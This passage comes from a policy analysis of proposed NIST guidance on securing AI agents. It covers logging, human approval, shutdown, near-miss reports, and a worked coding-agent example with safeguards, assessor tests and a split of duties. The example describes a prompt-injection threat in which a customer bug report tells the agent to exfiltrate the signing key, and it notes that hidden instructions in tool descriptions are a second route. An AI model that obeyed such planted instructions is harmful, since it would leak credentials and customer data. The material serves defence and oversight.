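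Companies also need to know how long to keep the records. Hayum and colleagues suggest a minimum such as 30 days for data on agents' behaviour, but acknowledge that many customers want suppliers to keep nothing. Thirty days would have been enough for the Hugging Face attack, but not for Anthropic's earliest cases, which the company took months to discover. A year would be a safer minimum for basic records of actions and connections. Companies could delete the contents of messages sooner to protect privacy.

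Commenters agree that **human approval** stops working when people have to approve too much. The OpenID Foundation wants software to enforce rules that users set in advance. Hayum and colleagues want a specific list of actions that require approval, and warn that oversight is an illusion if an agent takes 50 actions and shows a person only three. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. It concluded that experienced users still oversee the agent, but differently.

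Interrupting an agent is useful during a long task, but it cannot reverse a payment or recall an email. Guidance should therefore require human approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments and permanent deletions. An assessor can test this by trying each action without approval and by mixing some obviously wrong approval requests in with the ordinary ones. If reviewers approve most of the wrong requests, the company needs fewer requests or better reviewers.

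**Shutdown** can also cause damage. Saul, who leads an Amazon team that helps cloud customers during incidents, warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2025) that stopping an agent can leave other systems with corrupted data. He recommends listing every credential an AI system uses, assigning each one a human owner, and deciding in advance who may accept the consequences of a shutdown. A company should also set a time limit for completing a shutdown. The assessor can order a stop during a realistic test run, measure the time until the last credential stops working, and check what happened to unfinished work.

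### Outsiders and near-misses

Rules on **notice to affected outsiders** need a deadline that runs from when staff have good reason to suspect their agent reached someone else's system. A first notice could give the time, the addresses and accounts involved, and a person to contact, with a fuller explanation later. An assessor cannot wait for an incident, but can send a test complaint to the company's public contact address and time how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the agent. Hayum and colleagues ask CAISI to explore a standard way for online services, such as shops and social media sites, to report agents' behaviour. These services may notice a problem before the agent's operator does.

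**Near-miss reports** need a practical threshold, because nobody could read them all if a company reported every blocked connection. A workable rule would be to report an event if one safeguard failed and only another safeguard or luck prevented harm. For example, a hijacked agent might try to email an invoice to a stranger and be stopped only by the mail server. The assessor can check compliance by comparing a month of security alerts with the reports the company filed. Guidance should also specify who receives the reports and how their source will be protected.

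### A coding agent with access to a repository

Suppose a software company gives a coding agent access to its repository, the shared store of its code. A developer assigns the agent a customer's bug report. The agent copies the code to a separate branch, downloads the software packages it needs, fixes the bug, runs tests and asks to merge its changes into the main branch. A build system turns the main branch into the finished product and signs it with a secret key so customers can check where it came from.

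Customers write the bug reports, so an attacker can plant an instruction in one. The instruction might be for the agent to change the build settings so that the system sends the signing key to an outside address. The five safeguards below would make that harder. The numbers in them are starting points, because researchers have not measured which limits work best.

1. **The agent has its own credential, which covers one repository, allows changes only on the agent's own branches and expires after an hour.** If the agent used a developer's login, an attacker could reach every project open to that developer. The assessor uses the agent's credential to try to read another repository, change the main branch and alter its build settings, then tries a normally permitted action after 61 minutes. All four attempts should fail. The evidence for limiting access is strong, but the evidence for one hour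 is weak. *Review by June 2027.*

2. **The agent runs on a disposable machine that holds no live credentials and can connect only to the repository and a read-only package store.** An agent without the signing key cannot reveal it, and one without outside connections has fewer ways to send out other data. The assessor searches the machine for credentials, tries to reach an outside website by name and by numerical address, and tries to leave a file in the package store. The evidence is strong when the isolation really works, but the Hugging Face attack showed that a package store can become a way out. *Review by December 2027, and repeat the test after every network change.*

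3. **Someone other than the developer who assigned the task approves each merge, and any later change cancels the approval.** The developer may be eager to finish, and an agent could otherwise add harmful code after the review. The assessor tries to merge unapproved code, then gets approval for a change, alters one line and tries again. The assessor also puts harmless but noticeable faults into ten changes and counts how many the reviewers find. There is good evidence that software can enforce the approval, but much weaker evidence that reviewers will notice a carefully hidden attack. *Review by June 2027.*

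4. **The agent uses only approved tools and fixed versions of packages, and stops using a tool if its description changes.** A model reads a tool's description and may follow instructions hidden in it. The assessor changes one word in the description of a test tool and offers a newer version of a test package. The agent's software should refuse both until someone approves them. The evidence is moderate. The OpenID Foundation cites demonstrations in which malicious tools stole login keys through AI applications, but these do not show how often such attacks happen or how many this rule would prevent. It could also delay security fixes, so the company needs a deadline for reviewing updates. *Review by June 2027.*

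5. **A separate system records every command, tool request and refusal, and the agent cannot change the records.** Without such records, investigators may be unable to establish what happened, because they cannot rely on reproducing a failure. The assessor tries to delete a record using administrator rights on the agent's machine, then disconnects the recording system to see whether the agent stops. The evidence is strong that investigators need such records, but weak that records alone prevent attacks. *Review by December 2027.*

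Much of this comes from ordinary software security, as a comparison with SP 800-53 shows.

| Safeguard | What carries over | What needs new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Own credential | Least privilege (AC-6) | Link each action to both the agent and the person it works for; match the expiry to the task |
| Disposable machine | Deny by default (SC-7(5)) | Check what shared services can reach and whether agents can leave messages there |
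| Approval of merges | Separation of duties (AC-5) | A second agent does not count as an independent reviewer |
| Fixed tools and packages | Checks on signed components (CM-14) | Treat a tool's description as carefully as its code |
| Protected records | Protection of audit information (AU-9) | Record what the agent read as well as what it did |

The five safeguards leave some gaps. If the repository is public, a hijacked agent can publish customer data from the bug report by writing it into its own branch. The second safeguard would not prevent this, because the agent needs its connection to the repository. The company would have to keep the agent's branches private until someone has checked them.

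### Who is responsible for each safeguard

Four parties may be involved. The model developer trains the model, an evaluator tests it, a deployer uses it in an agent, and a tool provider supplies services the agent connects to. One company can fill several of these roles. For the coding agent, guidance could divide the work among them as follows.

| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Publish dated results of attacks on coding agents; warn customers before changing or withdrawing a model |
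| Evaluator | Test the model together with its tools and harness; prove that test machines are offline; list what it did not test |
| Deployer | Set the task, permissions, connections and approvals; keep the records; stop the agent; repeat tests after changes |
| Tool provider | Accept narrow, short-lived credentials; announce changes; end access when the customer asks |

Even a sensible division can leave a gap. Suppose the bug reports come from an online service run by a tool provider. When the agent first connects, the service issues a refresh token that the agent can use to get new access tokens for months. The company later discovers that an attacker has hijacked the agent. It stops the agent and revokes every credential the company itself issued, so its staff consider the shutdown complete. The provider would end the agent's access on request, but nobody at the company contacts it.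 If the attacker has copied the refresh token, they can therefore keep reading bug reports, including those about unfixed security flaws.

Both companies carried out their duties as they understood them, but neither took responsibility for revoking the credentials the provider had issued. Guidance could require the deployer to list every credential the agent holds, whoever issued it, and to request revocation of each one. The provider would have to end access within a set time and confirm that it had done so. During a drill, the assessor would try the old refresh token to check that it no longer works. The OpenID Foundation suggests using a common standard to send such security notices automatically, so that the deployer wouldn't have to contact each provider by hand.

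The Irregular tests exposed a similar gap between developer and evaluator, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked that the machines were offline. Two organisations can share the work on a safeguard, but one named person should be responsible for confirming that it works.

Model updates can also leave no one responsible for a safeguard. Hayum and colleagues explain that a developer that supplies a model over the internet can confirm which version answered a request. It cannot vouch for the harness, tools or instructions a customer added. If the model or any of these additions changes, an evaluator's result may no longer describe the system. The deployer is best placed to repeat the tests because it can see all the parts, but a small company may not have the staff. It could buy the whole agent from a single supplier, which would then control more of the system and could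 take on more of the testing.

### The case for publishing early and the case for waiting

Early guidance could turn a poor idea into a common requirement. NIST took 13 years to reverse the password advice in its 2004 appendix, and companies kept the old rules for years after that. Agents are changing much faster than passwords did. Anthropic warns that detailed rules could lock in a design before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

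Rules can also favour companies whose products already comply. Wallsten and Oh Lam give agent identity as an example. Several companies want NIST to build on their own approach, and if NIST chose one, competitors would have to adapt to it. Compliance also costs small companies more relative to their size. Wallsten and Oh Lam found only one commenter that raised this directly, the App Association, which represents software developers. They do not consider capture by one company a major problem at present, because the commenters sell many different parts of an agent. They worry more that once NIST chooses a design, companies may have little choice but to follow it.

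Early guidance can entrench bad rules, but waiting also has risks. Anthropic argues in its submission that NIST could spread practices that companies would otherwise have "rediscovered one costly lesson at a time". The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, wants NIST to publish early and revise often, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Companies are already connecting agents without waiting for NIST. The OpenID Foundation reports that managers give identity teams days to connect an agent, so the teams reuse permanent access keys that were easy to set up. These keys become harder to replace once many products depend on them, so a lack of guidance can entrench bad habits.

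A calculation with invented figures shows how much the value of publishing early depends on correcting mistakes quickly. Suppose 10,000 companies use coding agents, and each year 1% of them have an incident that costs $200,000. Half the companies would follow guidance, which would halve their risk, so publishing a year earlier would prevent 25 incidents and save $5 million. But suppose the early text also has a 20% chance of containing a useless rule that costs each company following it $2,000 a year. The expected cost is $2 million for every year the rule lasts. Publishing early would therefore save an expected $3 million overall if NIST corrects the rule after one year, but lose $21 million if NIST takes 13 years.

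### Stable principles with dated annexes

NIST could reduce this risk by separating advice that should last from details that may soon change. The main document would contain principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs and enforcing the limits outside the model. A short technical annex for each particular use, such as coding or email agents, would contain the exact rules, tests and numbers, the evidence for them, and a review date. For the coding agent, the need for a separate credential would go in the main document and the one-hour limit in the annex.

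NIST used a similar arrangement in FIPS 140-2, its 2001 standard for encryption modules, which listed approved methods in separate annexes. NIST could update the lists without asking the Secretary of Commerce to approve a new standard. But products still had to wait for validation, so updating the text faster did not necessarily make safer products available sooner.

Legal references would be a larger problem for agents. When a federal regulation incorporates a document by reference, it adopts a particular edition, and later revisions do not apply until the agency changes its rule. A regulation that cited the 2027 annex could still require the one-hour limit in 2032. Regulators could avoid this by making only the principles compulsory and accepting the current annex as one way to meet them. A company with a different but equally safe design could use its own test results instead. This would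 also help small competitors if they could afford the tests.

If NIST published six annexes and reviewed each one every six months, its staff would have 12 reviews a year, in addition to handling public comments. That is ambitious for an agency that had not released a draft of either agent overlay by early December 2026. Anthropic advises NIST to write standards for particular products only if it has the resources to keep up with them. NIST could start with one annex for coding agents, where it can automate many of the tests, and add another only after it has completed the first review on time.

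NIST also has to decide what happens if it misses a review date. If the annex expired automatically, companies could lose useful protections because an office was short of staff. If it stayed in force unchanged, the review date would have little effect. NIST could reasonably compromise by keeping the annex online with a prominent warning that its review is overdue, and by barring assessors from failing a company solely because it departs from one of the annex's numbers. The principles would still apply, so a company could replace a one-hour token with a two-hour token, but not with an employee's password.
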